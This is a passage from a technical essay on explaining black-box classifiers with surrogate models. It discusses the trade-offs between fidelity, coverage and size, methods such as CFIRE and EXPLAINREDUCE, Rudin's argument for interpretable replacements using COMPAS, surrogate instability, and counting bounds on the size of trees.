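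The bank-marketing data also shows how fixing the fidelity can go wrong. After the first stage of the search on the ensemble of ten trees, the method had found no rules. The empty list, which assigns every customer to the majority class, had a fidelity of 98.1%, so at ε = 2% it is the smallest sufficient surrogate. Minimising size favours this kind of answer unless each class has its own tolerance.

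### When the surrogate is too large to read

The obvious objection is that 218 rules, or the second lender's 400 leaves, explain nothing to a human reader. That seems true of human readers, and reporting the number of rules or leaves does not make the tree easier to follow.

A large faithful surrogate can be useful even if nobody reads all of it. A customer needs only the rule that covers her own case. Once the rule list was built, Lal and colleagues could look up explanations for 1,000 cases in 6 to 20 seconds, depending on the dataset. Anchors, which searches for a new rule each time, took between four minutes and almost four hours. A program can also check every leaf of a large tree for a forbidden pattern, such as a refusal that depends on age alone. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose using the surrogate to narrow the search for inputs on which the original model breaks a rule.

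If the purpose requires one person to understand the whole classifier, none of this helps, but a size cap would not have produced a short, faithful explanation of the second lender's classifier either. Someone who fixes the fidelity first learns that they have found no adequate surrogate within the reader's limit. They can then decide openly whether to accept lower fidelity, allow a richer explanation language, explain the classifier in parts, or stop using it.

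A limit on how much people can read therefore still has a place in this approach, but it applies after the measurement. Someone also has to use judgement to choose ε or a point on the frontier. If the lender chooses, publishing the sizes found at several tolerances, such as 10%, 5% and 2%, would at least let outsiders see the options it rejected.

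## Explain the classifier in parts when no small surrogate fits

A balanced tree with 400 leaves is too large to read, but any one applicant's path through it has only eight or nine tests. On the third view, if no readable surrogate copies f everywhere, the explainer can keep each piece of the explanation short and faithful, and accept that nobody will read all the pieces together. This doesn't hurt an applicant who wants to understand her own refusal, but it may make it much harder for a regulator to understand the lender's policy.

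### Coverage as a third quantity

The coverage of an explanation is the share of inputs from D to which it applies. Every input reaches some leaf of a surrogate tree, so a tree has a coverage of 100%. A single rule usually covers much less, and its fidelity has to be measured on the inputs it covers:

fidelity on covered inputs = Pr[g(x) = f(x) | g applies to x].

Take the bank with 16 equally likely applicants, which approves people who have stable employment and either both existing debt and a good credit history or neither. Suppose the explanation is a list of IF–THEN rules with no default class. The best results for several combinations of size and coverage are these:

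| Rules | Coverage | Best fidelity on covered applicants | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | refuse everyone |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | refuse if no stable employment |
| 2 | 75% | 83% | refuse if no stable employment; refuse if no debt |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | refuse if no stable employment; refuse if debt and poor credit history; refuse if no debt and good credit history |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | the same three rules, and one for each kind of approval |

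With one rule, halving the coverage raises fidelity from 75% to 100%. At 75% coverage, full fidelity requires three rules. An explainer can choose two of coverage, fidelity and size, but those choices limit the third. Poyiadzi and colleagues set out several such problems, including finding the most faithful linear model for a fixed coverage and number of features.

Coverage, like fidelity, can make an explanation look better than it is. The three rules in the fourth row are perfectly faithful and cover three quarters of the applicants, but they explain no approvals. So coverage also needs to be reported separately for each class that f assigns.

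A part is close to useless if it doesn't specify the region it covers, because changing the region can reverse a feature's apparent effect. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to a neural network around one input and varied the radius of the region. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest region they show and negative in the narrower ones.

### A tree that nobody writes out

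A surrogate tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, which may be too many to build, let alone read. The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues never builds the tree. It supports three operations on any node:

- determine whether the node is a leaf,
- if it isn't, find the feature that the tree tests there, and
- if it is, find the class that the tree assigns.

A node's address is the list of feature values on the path to it, such as "stable employment, no debt". To explain one decision, the algorithm starts at the root, finds the feature tested there, adds the applicant's value for that feature to the address, and repeats until it reaches a leaf. It then proposes the features on the path as the reason for f's output. If the tree is faithful enough, these features are a sufficient reason for most inputs. The algorithm checks each proposed reason with queries to f before returning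 it.

Since no tree is stored anywhere, the algorithm has to work out each test from f itself. It does this by measuring noise sensitivity. Draw a random input x, and make a noisy copy x′ by redrawing each feature at random with probability p. The noise sensitivity NS(f) is the probability that f(x) and f(x′) differ. The score of feature i is the average drop in noise sensitivity from fixing it:

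score(i) = NS(f) − ½ × [NS(f with i = yes) + NS(f with i = no)].

The tree tests the feature with the highest score. The noise sensitivity for the bank is 0.131 at p = 0.2. Fixing employment at "no" reduces it to 0, because f then refuses everyone, and fixing it at "yes" raises it to 0.18. The average of these is 0.09, which is 0.041 below the original, so employment scores 0.041. Debt and credit history score 0.036 each and income scores 0, so the tree tests employment first. Among employed applicants, debt and credit history then score 0.08 each, and income still scores 0.

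Anchors instead adds whichever feature most increases the share of matching applicants who get the same decision. But for an employed applicant, no single further feature changes that share, so Anchors cannot distinguish the two features that matter from the rest. Blanc and colleagues point out that when f depends only on such a pair among d features, Anchors may include all d − 2 irrelevant features in its reason. Choosing features by noise sensitivity avoids this because fixing debt makes f steadier even when it leaves the approval rate unchanged.

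The computation needed for a path grows with the tree's depth, not its number of leaves. For a tree of depth 20, the algorithm chooses 20 features, while building the full tree would require choosing about a million. Each choice takes time proportional to the square of the number of features.

Debt and credit history are tied, so sampling error decides which comes first. If the algorithm drew fresh samples for every applicant, one path might test debt first and another credit history, and the paths would no longer belong to a single tree. Reusing the same random draws at each node prevents this. Every path also has the same length k, so with k = 3 the reason for refusing someone without stable employment will list two more features, even though the first test already settles the refusal.

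### What the guarantee is worth

Blanc and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a reason with error at most ε for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. The reason's size is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and C, where C is the average size of the smallest exact sufficient reason. For half of the bank's applicants, the smallest exact reason has one feature, for a quarter it has two and for a quarter it has three, so C is 1.75. The size bound does not depend on the number of features d, so if the bank recorded a thousand irrelevant facts about each applicant, the search would take longer but the bound would stay the same.

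The polynomial is enormous, however. The proof bounds the depth of an accurate tree by a multiple of C²/(εδ)⁹ and later cubes that bound. With ε = δ = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the cubed bound allows reasons of more than 10⁵⁴ features for a bank that looks at four. The theorem therefore describes how the length of a reason scales but gives no usable number for a real classifier, and the paper contains no experiments that might supply one. Anyone who ran the algorithm would have to pick a depth k, which is again a size budget. If k is too small, users can tell, because the final check rejects bad reasons and the explainer can report how often that happens.

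The theorem also assumes yes-or-no features and uniformly distributed inputs. Blanc and colleagues believe that neither assumption is essential and attribute both to the existing analysis of how the tree is learned. One of their main tools already works for any distribution with independent features, but income and employment in a loan file are not independent.

Finally, the theorem lets the algorithm fail on a share δ of inputs and doesn't restrict which ones. If a lender refuses 5% of applicants and δ is 10%, the algorithm could fail on every refused applicant and still satisfy the theorem.

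### Turning local explanations into rules

LIME and SHAP explain each input separately, with no shared tree behind the explanations. A thousand of them are as hard to read as a large surrogate, so several methods try to condense them. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, turn them into a set of boxes, each of which sets a lower and an upper limit on a few features. For each class, CFIRE works as follows:

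1. Collect the inputs that f puts in the class and run a local explainer on each. A feature is important for an input if it carries more than 1% of the total weight.
2. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these inputs. Keep a set only if adding any other feature would lose some of the inputs.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box that contains its inputs. If inputs from other classes also fall in the box, use a decision tree of depth at most seven to divide it.
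4. Select boxes one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

The second step shortens the list. If employment is important for every applicant for whom debt and credit history are both important, CFIRE keeps the set of three features and drops the pair. It runs the whole procedure with each of three local explainers (LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method) and keeps the rules that match f most accurately on the inputs used.

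Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, 700 in all. They compared CFIRE with Anchors, whose rules can also be collected into a global explanation. They ran Anchors once with a limit equal to the number of boxes that CFIRE had used, and once with no limit. Precision reflects only the errors on covered inputs, while F1 also falls when inputs are left uncovered. Five of the datasets gave these averages:

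| Data | CFIRE: boxes | CFIRE: F1 / precision | Anchors, limited: F1 / precision | Anchors, unlimited: rules | Anchors, unlimited: F1 / precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home-equity credit | 14.0 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 68.5 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Spam | 9.2 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.70 | 21.7 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Wine | 4.3 | 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.88 | 10.4 | 0.87 / 0.95 |
| Vehicle shapes | 19.5 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 36.6 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
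| Dry beans | 34.5 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 64.0 | 0.87 / 0.87 |

In the wine row, CFIRE's boxes are fairly precise, but its F1 score is much lower, probably because many test wines fall outside every box. Each box extends only as far as the most extreme inputs used to draw it, and only 36 inputs were available for wine.

The size budget here is the limit on the number of rules. With the limit, Anchors failed on 564 of the 700 networks, either because some class had no rule or because precision was no better than chance. Without it, Anchors failed on 65, using 2.2 times as many rules on average. CFIRE failed on 13. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, since the limit was the number of rules that happened to suit CFIRE, and without the limit Anchors beat CFIRE on both F1 and precision for eight of the 14 datasets. But a budget set without looking at the classifier and the method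 is no fairer, and this experiment suggests how many failures such a budget can cause.

It would also be hard to set one limit for all the networks, even on a single dataset. The 50 credit networks were almost equally accurate, yet the number of boxes had a mean of 14.0 and a standard deviation of 10.6. Only part of this variation comes from the networks, because the number of boxes also depends on the local explainer. For the same 50 networks, CFIRE needed an average of 8.4 boxes with LIME and 23.3 with SHAP, at the same F1 of 0.87.

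### Keeping a few local models

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many local explanations are interchangeable. A linear model fitted around one applicant often works just as well for similar applicants. Their procedure generates a large set of local models, computes the error of every model on every input, and keeps only k models. An input is covered if at least one of the k models predicts f's output to within a chosen error.

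The procedure picks the models greedily, each time adding the one that covers the most new inputs. This guarantees at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the best possible coverage, or 67% of that for k = 5. In a test with 100 LIME explanations on each of four datasets, the five chosen models covered between 78% and 86% of the inputs on average, within two percentage points of the best possible five. Other versions of the procedure minimise the average error, or give error and coverage equal weight.

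On 12 datasets, half of them classification tasks, about five models chosen from 500 were usually as close to f as all 500 together. One black box was a random forest that separates particle jets from quarks and particle jets from gluons. The procedure summarised it with four logistic regressions, whose coefficients agreed with physical theory, for example in treating wider jets as more gluon-like.

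The user normally sets k in advance. Seppäläinen and colleagues justify a small k by showing that the error falls little beyond five models, which is a better justification than most size budgets have. An explainer could instead add models until coverage reaches a target, such as 90%, and report the number used.

The explanation is larger than the five models, though, because a linear model doesn't show which inputs it is meant for. Each input used in the selection gets the model with the lowest error on it, which the procedure can find because it already has f's output for that input. A new input gets the model assigned to its nearest neighbour among the old ones. A reader therefore needs the five models, the old inputs with their assignments, and a measure of distance. Assigning models by nearest neighbour can also go wrong. On census data about incomes, one linear model for everybody had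 a lower average error on new inputs than even the full set of local models, although it came within the chosen error for only about 60% of people.

Each of CFIRE's boxes specifies which inputs it applies to, but the boxes can overlap. On data about blood donors, one box predicts no donation for people who have given between 250 and 4,250 millilitres of blood. Another predicts a donation for people who have given between 1,250 and 8,500 millilitres and whose last donation was recent. A recent donor who has given 3,000 millilitres is in both boxes. CFIRE settles such cases by using the box that was more accurate on the inputs it was built from.

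### Rules that take over some of the decisions

A hybrid model also lets the readable part make decisions. The model in Wang and Lin's *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) uses two sets of rules. An input that satisfies any positive rule gets the positive class. Otherwise, an input that satisfies any negative rule gets the negative class. If no rule applies, the black box decides. Wang and Lin define the model's transparency as the share of inputs that the rules classify, which is the coverage of the rules. An earlier paper, *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018), presents the same kind of model.

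The learner chooses the rules to minimise

error + α₁ × (number of conditions) − α₂ × transparency.

The error here compares the hybrid's decisions with the true outcomes, and the formula has no term for agreement with f. Suppose the learner considers the rule "approve anyone with a high income and a good credit history" for the bank. Four of the 16 possible kinds of applicant satisfy it, and f approves only one of them. If most people who satisfy the rule repay their loans, the learner may well adopt it, and the hybrid will then approve three kinds of applicant that f would have refused.

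When a rule covers someone, it is now the exact reason for the decision, so there is no fidelity gap. But the rule explains a different system from f, so someone whom f refused last month can't rely on it to explain that refusal. f also remains as opaque as before on the inputs that the rules leave to it. Wang and Lin say clearly that they aim to replace the black box on some inputs, not to explain it, and they suggest using a separate explainer for the rest.

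The weight α₁ penalizes size. Each positive rule in the best solution must cover at least a share α₁ of the training data, which is 1% when α₁ = 0.01. The user can't directly set coverage, the share of cases the rules decide, and the weights give only rough control over it. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) reports that the same settings gave quite different coverage when only the random seed changed. On census income data, coverage jumped from 0 to about 50% as the weight on coverage passed 0.01. A lender who wanted rules to decide 20% of its cases might not find a weight that gives that coverage.

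### Questions about the whole classifier

Suppose a regulator asks whether a lender's classifier ever uses age. A faithful explanation of a single case can't rule this out, because the classifier may use other features in other cases. For half of the lender's applicants, "no stable employment" is a complete and exact reason for refusal, but the classifier uses debt and credit history for everyone else.

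Collecting more explanations is a slow way to find features that rarely affect the decision. If age affects the decision for one applicant in 1,000, a random sample of 500 applicants has a 61% chance of including no such applicant. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 applicants. Even then, the explanations would have to include age whenever it mattered, and faithful explanations do not always include the same features. For one of the blood-donation networks, the rules that CFIRE built from LIME used the amount of blood given and the time since the last donation. The rules it built from Integrated Gradients also used the time since the first donation. Their F1 scores were 0.899 and 0.895, so comparing their fidelity does not show whether the network uses that feature.

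A single global surrogate, such as a tree with 99% fidelity, may also leave out a feature that matters to one applicant in 1,000. Only an exact copy of the classifier would rule out such omissions.

The implicit tree of Blanc and colleagues comes closer than separate explanations do. With uniform yes-or-no inputs, a feature's exact score at the root is zero only if f never depends on it. But if changing the feature alters the output for one input in 1,000, its score with p = 0.2 is at most 0.0001, and distinguishing this from zero would take very many queries. Testing f directly takes far fewer queries. The regulator can draw 3,000 applicants, change only their ages, and compare f's outputs before and after. A single changed decision proves that f uses age. If nothing changes, the regulator can be 95% confident that these changes of age would affect fewer than about one applicant in 1,000.

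This test works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask. Nobody would have tested whether a fungal nail infection lowers a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, and Bastani and colleagues found that pattern because they had a tree to read. An explainer can read an implicit tree in a similar way by writing out its first four layers, then following individual paths below them wherever something looks odd. Those four layers contain 15 tests, as many as the diabetes tree.

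## Replace the black box instead of explaining it

Someone who caps the size, fixes the fidelity or explains the classifier in parts still leaves f in charge of the decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is the wrong aim when decisions deeply affect people's lives, as in bail, parole or medicine. Organisations should instead build a model that people can read and let that model decide. Her case has three steps:

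1. A surrogate that sometimes disagrees with f is wrong somewhere.
2. A surrogate that never disagrees with f equals f, so nobody needs f any more.
3. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or the number of late payments, a readable model often predicts as well as a black box.

### Wrong somewhere

Rudin illustrates the first step with a surrogate that has 90% fidelity. A tenth of its explanations are wrong and nobody can be sure which, so people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust f.

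An explainer with query access to the black box can easily check whether the surrogate agrees with it on an applicant's file by running both models and comparing the answers. Anyone who publishes the surrogate can withhold its explanation from applicants on whom the two disagree, or follow Yao and colleagues, who advise flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

Even when the models agree, the path through the tree may be a poor reason for f's output. How often this happens depends on which leaves contain the tree's errors, so "a tenth" is only a rough guide to the number of bad explanations.

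The inference that a bad surrogate means a bad classifier is even weaker. Low fidelity is a defect of g, and years of repayment records may give a lender good grounds to trust f. But a lender who offers the surrogate as the reason to trust f has no answer to that objection, and also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

### A perfect copy may still be unreadable

Suppose an exact copy of a lender's classifier f is a tree with 400 leaves. The lender could replace f with the tree and make the same decisions, so Rudin is right that f has become unnecessary. But she is wrong to add that f would therefore be interpretable, because a tree with 400 leaves is hard to understand. Yao and colleagues recommend that anyone who needs a complex surrogate publish readable summaries beside it, but those summaries are also imperfect, so the problem of fidelity returns.

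Replacing f with a large copy can still be worthwhile. In an appendix, Rudin describes a credit model that refuses a loan if any condition on a list holds, such as "at least four bad past trades". The list could contain hundreds of conditions, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies to her, and that condition actually decided her case. The model is less helpful to approved applicants, who would have to be told that none of the hundreds of conditions applies.

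An exact copy also repeats f's mistakes, so a lender who plans to replace f has little reason to copy it. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley argues that someone who wants a readable model to use should maximise its accuracy and treat f as at most a training aid, whereas someone who wants to understand f should maximise fidelity. For the second purpose, a surrogate that outperforms f is a bad result, because it may hide f's limitations.

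Even an almost perfect copy can be a poor replacement. Bewley reports on decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the programs on over 99.9% of unseen test inputs, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. A small difference in steering can take a car into situations that never arose when the original program drove, and agreement on the original's own inputs is weak evidence of how a tree will perform there. The danger is smaller for a loan classifier, since the decision on one applicant does not determine who applies next.

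### COMPAS and a list of three rules

For the third step, Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire. She compares it with a rule list found by CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules, in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

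- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

CORELS minimises the error plus a penalty for each rule, and it proves that no other rule list has a lower total on the training data. This took under a minute on the Broward County data. Rudin warns that learners that add conditions one at a time might use 200 conditions when five would give the same accuracy. If such a learner fails to find a small accurate model, that is weak evidence that none exists.

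The short list has practical advantages too. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers and their mistakes are independent, about 75% of forms with 137 items contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three items. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is, and can allow for it. COMPAS ignores this as well, but many judges may not know that. A readable list can still be unfair. This one predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record, though anyone can see this and object.

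The comparison shows that courts could do without COMPAS, but it doesn't establish the broader claim that no black box could beat three rules. Experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. For the broader claim, she relies on other studies, in which readable machine-learning methods predicted recidivism about as well as standard ones.

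COMPAS is also her example of a surrogate that misled its readers. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that race affects them even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that the regression assumed a linear effect of age. They checked the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests. These would lie on a straight line if the score were linear in age, as the documentation states, but for general recidivism the estimated slope was −0.056 per year up to the age of 33, −0.032 from 33 to 50, and −0.021 after that. A regression that is linear in age therefore gets the scores wrong at some ages, and because age and race are correlated, the coefficient for race can absorb part of the error.

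After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. This does not show that COMPAS ignores race. Their data included none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse, and they say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. The direct test would have been to submit the same defendant's answers twice, changing one, but outsiders had only past scores.

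### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Islam and colleagues state the common view that readable models usually perform worse. Rudin calls it a myth that they must perform worse. She points out that a well-known chart of the trade-off, published by the US defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

Rudin's own evidence comes mostly from credit, criminal justice and engineering. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted equally well, and one won a prize. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. She worked on both projects, so they are not independent tests, but she fairly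 complains that the evidence on the other side is open to bias too, because journals prefer papers that report large gains, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method carefully and its competitors badly.

She also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist. The Rashomon set of a dataset contains all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. She conjectures that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This should hold best for small or noisy datasets, since more data can rule out more of the models.

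Researchers can partly test the conjecture. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that researchers can now list all the near-optimal models of some readable kinds: decision trees, sparse generalized additive models, and sparse scoring systems, which add up a few points per person. But a tree is near-optimal if it performs almost as well as the best tree, and even the best tree may perform worse than the best black box. The modeller therefore still has to train a black box and compare it with the trees.

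Rudin's comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, and both kinds of method have changed since, so the gap may be different now. In Eshbaugh's 2025 experiment on medical insurance costs, the gap in R² between the neural network and a plain linear regression was nine points. A tree or an additive model might close part of that gap, since linear regression is about the simplest readable model there is. The linear surrogate of the network did worse than both the network and the plain regression, so it is better to fit a readable replacement to the true outcomes than to f's outputs.

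One dataset cannot settle the general question, and the accuracy gap probably varies a lot between tasks. Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The second would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the first rule stricter by requiring the deployer to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. This is almost impossible to prove, because there is no complete list of readable model forms. The reporting rule needs only a careful comparison. If a lender makes 50,000 decisions a year and reports a gap of one percentage point, the readable model would make 500 more errors a year, and people can debate whether readability justifies them.

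### Matching outputs with the wrong feature

Suppose a lender's file has two yes-or-no features, A ("has a job") and B ("receives a monthly salary payment"). The black box f approves an applicant exactly when A is true, while the surrogate does so exactly when B is true.

| Share of applicants | A | B | f | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| 49% | no | no | refuse | refuse |
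| 1% | yes | no | approve | refuse |
| 1% | no | yes | refuse | approve |

The surrogate scores very well, with 98% fidelity both overall and within each of f's classes and a kappa of 0.96. But changing B alone changes the surrogate's answer for every applicant and never changes f's. A refused applicant who reads the surrogate and arranges a monthly salary payment will be refused again if A stays the same.

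Two further tests show the difference between f and g. The first changes one feature at a time and runs both models again. Changing A flips all of f's answers and none of g's, and changing B does the reverse. The second measures fidelity over a different D. Fidelity is zero among applicants for whom A and B differ, but a lender needs about 5,000 files to find 100 such people. If the explainer draws A and B independently, with equal chances of yes and no, fidelity is 50%. Unrealistic inputs are usually a fault in D, but here they separate the two features. If A and B coincided for every real applicant, no sample of real files could separate them.

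A learner that has both features would normally choose A, which gives 100% fidelity. It can't tell them apart if they agree for everyone in its sample, which has a 13% chance of happening with 100 inputs. I expect it is more common for A to be missing from the explainer's data, as happened with much of the COMPAS questionnaire.

A tight size budget can have the same effect. Suppose f approves anyone with at least two of three independent favourable features, each of which half the applicants have. An exact tree needs six leaves. With a budget of two leaves, a test on any one of the three features gives 75% fidelity. A test on a fourth feature, which f ignores but which matches its decisions for 90% of applicants, gives 90%. The most faithful tree within the budget therefore tests only a feature that f never uses.

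Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These terms fit the example well, since f approves most people who receive a monthly salary payment. High-fidelity surrogates can mislead users and auditors who treat them as more than summaries or trends.

### Refitting gives a different tree

Two surrogates of the same f can also differ from each other. A tree learner chooses each test using a random sample of inputs. If two tests are almost equally good, the choice between them depends on the sample, and everything further down the tree may change with it.

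Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, choose the sample size separately at each split to prevent this. They compare the best test with each rival and estimate the probability that a new sample of the same size would favour the rival. If these probabilities add up to more than 10%, they draw more inputs. For a single rival, the sample has to satisfy

n > 2z²σ² / d²,

where d is the observed difference between the two tests' gains, σ² is the variance of that difference per input, and z is 1.28 for a 10% risk. The 2 is there because the old sample and the new one both vary. With σ = 0.3, a difference of 0.01 takes about 3,000 inputs and a difference of 0.001 about 300,000. At 500,000 inputs they stop and take whichever test is ahead.

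They fitted 100 trees of up to 31 tests each to the same random forest, and repeated this for eight datasets. For comparison, they fitted another 100 trees, each using a single fixed sample nine times the size of the training data.

| Data | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common adaptive tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
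| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart traces | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |

Two trees count as different even if only a threshold differs, so some of the 100 would look much alike to a reader. Still, both kinds of tree agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs, with no significant difference between them, so no one could have told from a fidelity score that the tree would change on the next run.

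Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend the idea to other surrogates, including rule lists and formulas. They generate many candidates, group them by structure, and apply the same calculation to the best of each group. When two candidates are nearly tied, the required sample becomes extremely large, so they cap it and accept less stability. They also limit the surrogates' size, because larger ones come in more forms and are harder to stabilise. This reason for a size budget doesn't depend on readers, but it doesn't determine k either.

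A stable surrogate can still be wrong, because if A is missing from the data, every refit will choose B. Both papers also hold f fixed, and retraining f on new data would add further variation.

Models of the same data are known to disagree in similar ways. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes models that make similar predictions but give the features different importance, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that this raises doubts about how far to trust explanations. A surrogate is a model of f's outputs, so surrogates that make similar predictions can also differ in the importance they give the features.

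Having many good trees helps someone who replaces f because, as Rudin points out, an expert can pick the tree that makes most sense, and that tree then makes the decisions. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker likewise hold that a tree that makes the predictions can explain them even if chance shaped it, but that a tree meant to explain f has to be reproducible. An explainer can't choose whether f uses B, but can fit several equally faithful trees and test on f the features over which they differ.

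### When replacement is not an option

A regulator, a journalist or a refused applicant cannot replace a model that belongs to someone else. Rudin proposes changing the law, but a law that removes f would not explain the refusals already made with it. Secrecy limits this reply, however, because an auditor must first be able to query the model to fit a surrogate to chosen inputs or test single changes.

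Some tasks also have no readable model of equal accuracy. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition. She points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, about as accurately as the networks they came from. A reader can see which parts the model compared, but a neural network still computes how similar they are. The gap is wider for language. The trees that Ozaki and colleagues extracted matched how BERT chose pronouns in 360 sentences, but they could not fill in the missing words of ordinary text.

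Surrogates can suggest what to test, and this is the reply that best fits them as they are. Bewley describes the surrogate as a scientific instrument for examining the black box and revealing its flaws, and *Position* (2024) argues in its full title for explaining "to Question not to Justify". Rudin herself gives an example that supports this view. A neural network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the equipment and not the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explainable one, would have revealed this.

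A surrogate used for this purpose can have lower fidelity, because the reader checks each idea on f. Someone who reads the surrogate in the example above will suspect that f uses salary payments. If changing B for 100 applicants doesn't change f's answers, that becomes doubtful. But the same reader has no reason to suspect that having a job matters, because A does not appear in the surrogate. Testing the features that the surrogate leaves out is therefore worthwhile. For 30 features and 3,000 applicants, this takes at most 93,000 queries, including one for each applicant's unchanged file.

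## Does every classifier have a small, faithful surrogate?

Blanc and colleagues assume that many models of interest have no accurate tree of manageable size. If every classifier did have a readable surrogate within the tolerance, a fixed size budget would be fairly safe, because low fidelity would mean only that the explainer had not searched hard enough. Fairly simple mathematics shows that some classifiers have no such surrogate and what makes them hard to copy, but we need experiments to find out how common they are among trained models.

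### More classifiers than small trees

There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 different inputs with 20 yes-or-no features. A classifier may put each one in either of two classes, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible classifiers.

There are far fewer small trees. A tree with 31 leaves has 30 tests. There are about 2^52 shapes for such a tree, 20^30 (about 2^130) ways to choose the features for its tests, and 2^31 ways to label its leaves, which gives at most about 2^213 trees. This count includes smaller trees, because adding redundant tests turns any of them into a tree with 31 leaves. So a surrogate limited to 31 leaves can equal f for almost none of the possible classifiers.

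Even with a tolerance of 10%, very few classifiers have a good enough tree. Each tree is then good enough for every classifier that differs from it on at most 104,857 inputs, and there are at most 2^491,778 of those (the exponent is 2^20 times 0.469, the binary entropy of 0.1). All the trees together are therefore good enough for at most 2^491,991 classifiers, which is less than one in 2^556,000 of the total. Only one classifier in 2^89 has a tree with even 51% fidelity, although a single leaf always gets at least 50%.

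A somewhat larger budget doesn't help either. Each extra leaf multiplies the number of trees by at most 160 (four for the shape, 20 for the test and two for the class), so giving every classifier a surrogate with 90% fidelity would require a budget of at least 76,000 leaves. Replacing trees with another explanation language doesn't solve the problem. A description of b bits can pick out at most 2^b surrogates, so in any language some classifiers need at least 557,000 bits for 90% fidelity, or about 70,000 characters of plain text.

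This settles the question in the heading, but we can conclude little from it about the models that people train. Almost all of the 2^1,048,576 classifiers are random tables, in which f's output for one applicant gives no information about its output for another who differs in a single feature. A model that has learned anything useful from a sample can't be like that, because it has to use the cases it has seen to predict new ones. Trained models are also a tiny fraction of the total. A neural network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^320,000 different functions, and training presumably favours the more regular ones.

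### Simple rules that need enormous trees

Regularity alone does not guarantee a small tree. Suppose f approves an applicant if an even number of the n features are "yes". This rule, the parity function, takes one sentence to state. For 20 features, a network with a single hidden layer of 20 threshold units and 441 parameters can compute it, but it needs as large a tree as any function of 20 features does.

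To see why, consider a leaf whose path leaves at least one feature untested. Changing that feature always changes f's answer, so exactly half of the inputs in the leaf are approvals, and the leaf is right on half of them whatever its label. Only a leaf that tests all n features can do better. It holds a single input, and it gains half an input over guessing. With s leaves and uniform inputs, this gives

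fidelity ≤ 1/2 + s / 2^(n+1).

*The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general bound for features with any number of values, where approvals and refusals alternate like the squares of a chessboard. With 20 binary features, a tree with 1,000 leaves has a fidelity of at most 50.05%. A fidelity of 90% requires about 839,000 leaves, and an exact copy requires 1,048,576. An exact rule set for approvals would also be large, with 524,288 rules of 20 conditions each.

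Parity is an extreme case, and few lenders would use it. Majority is more realistic, because it resembles a credit scorecard that adds up points. Let f approve anyone with at least 11 of 21 favourable features, and let inputs again be uniform. The best tree with one test picks any feature and follows it, which gives

1/2 + C(20, 10) / 2^21 = 58.8%,

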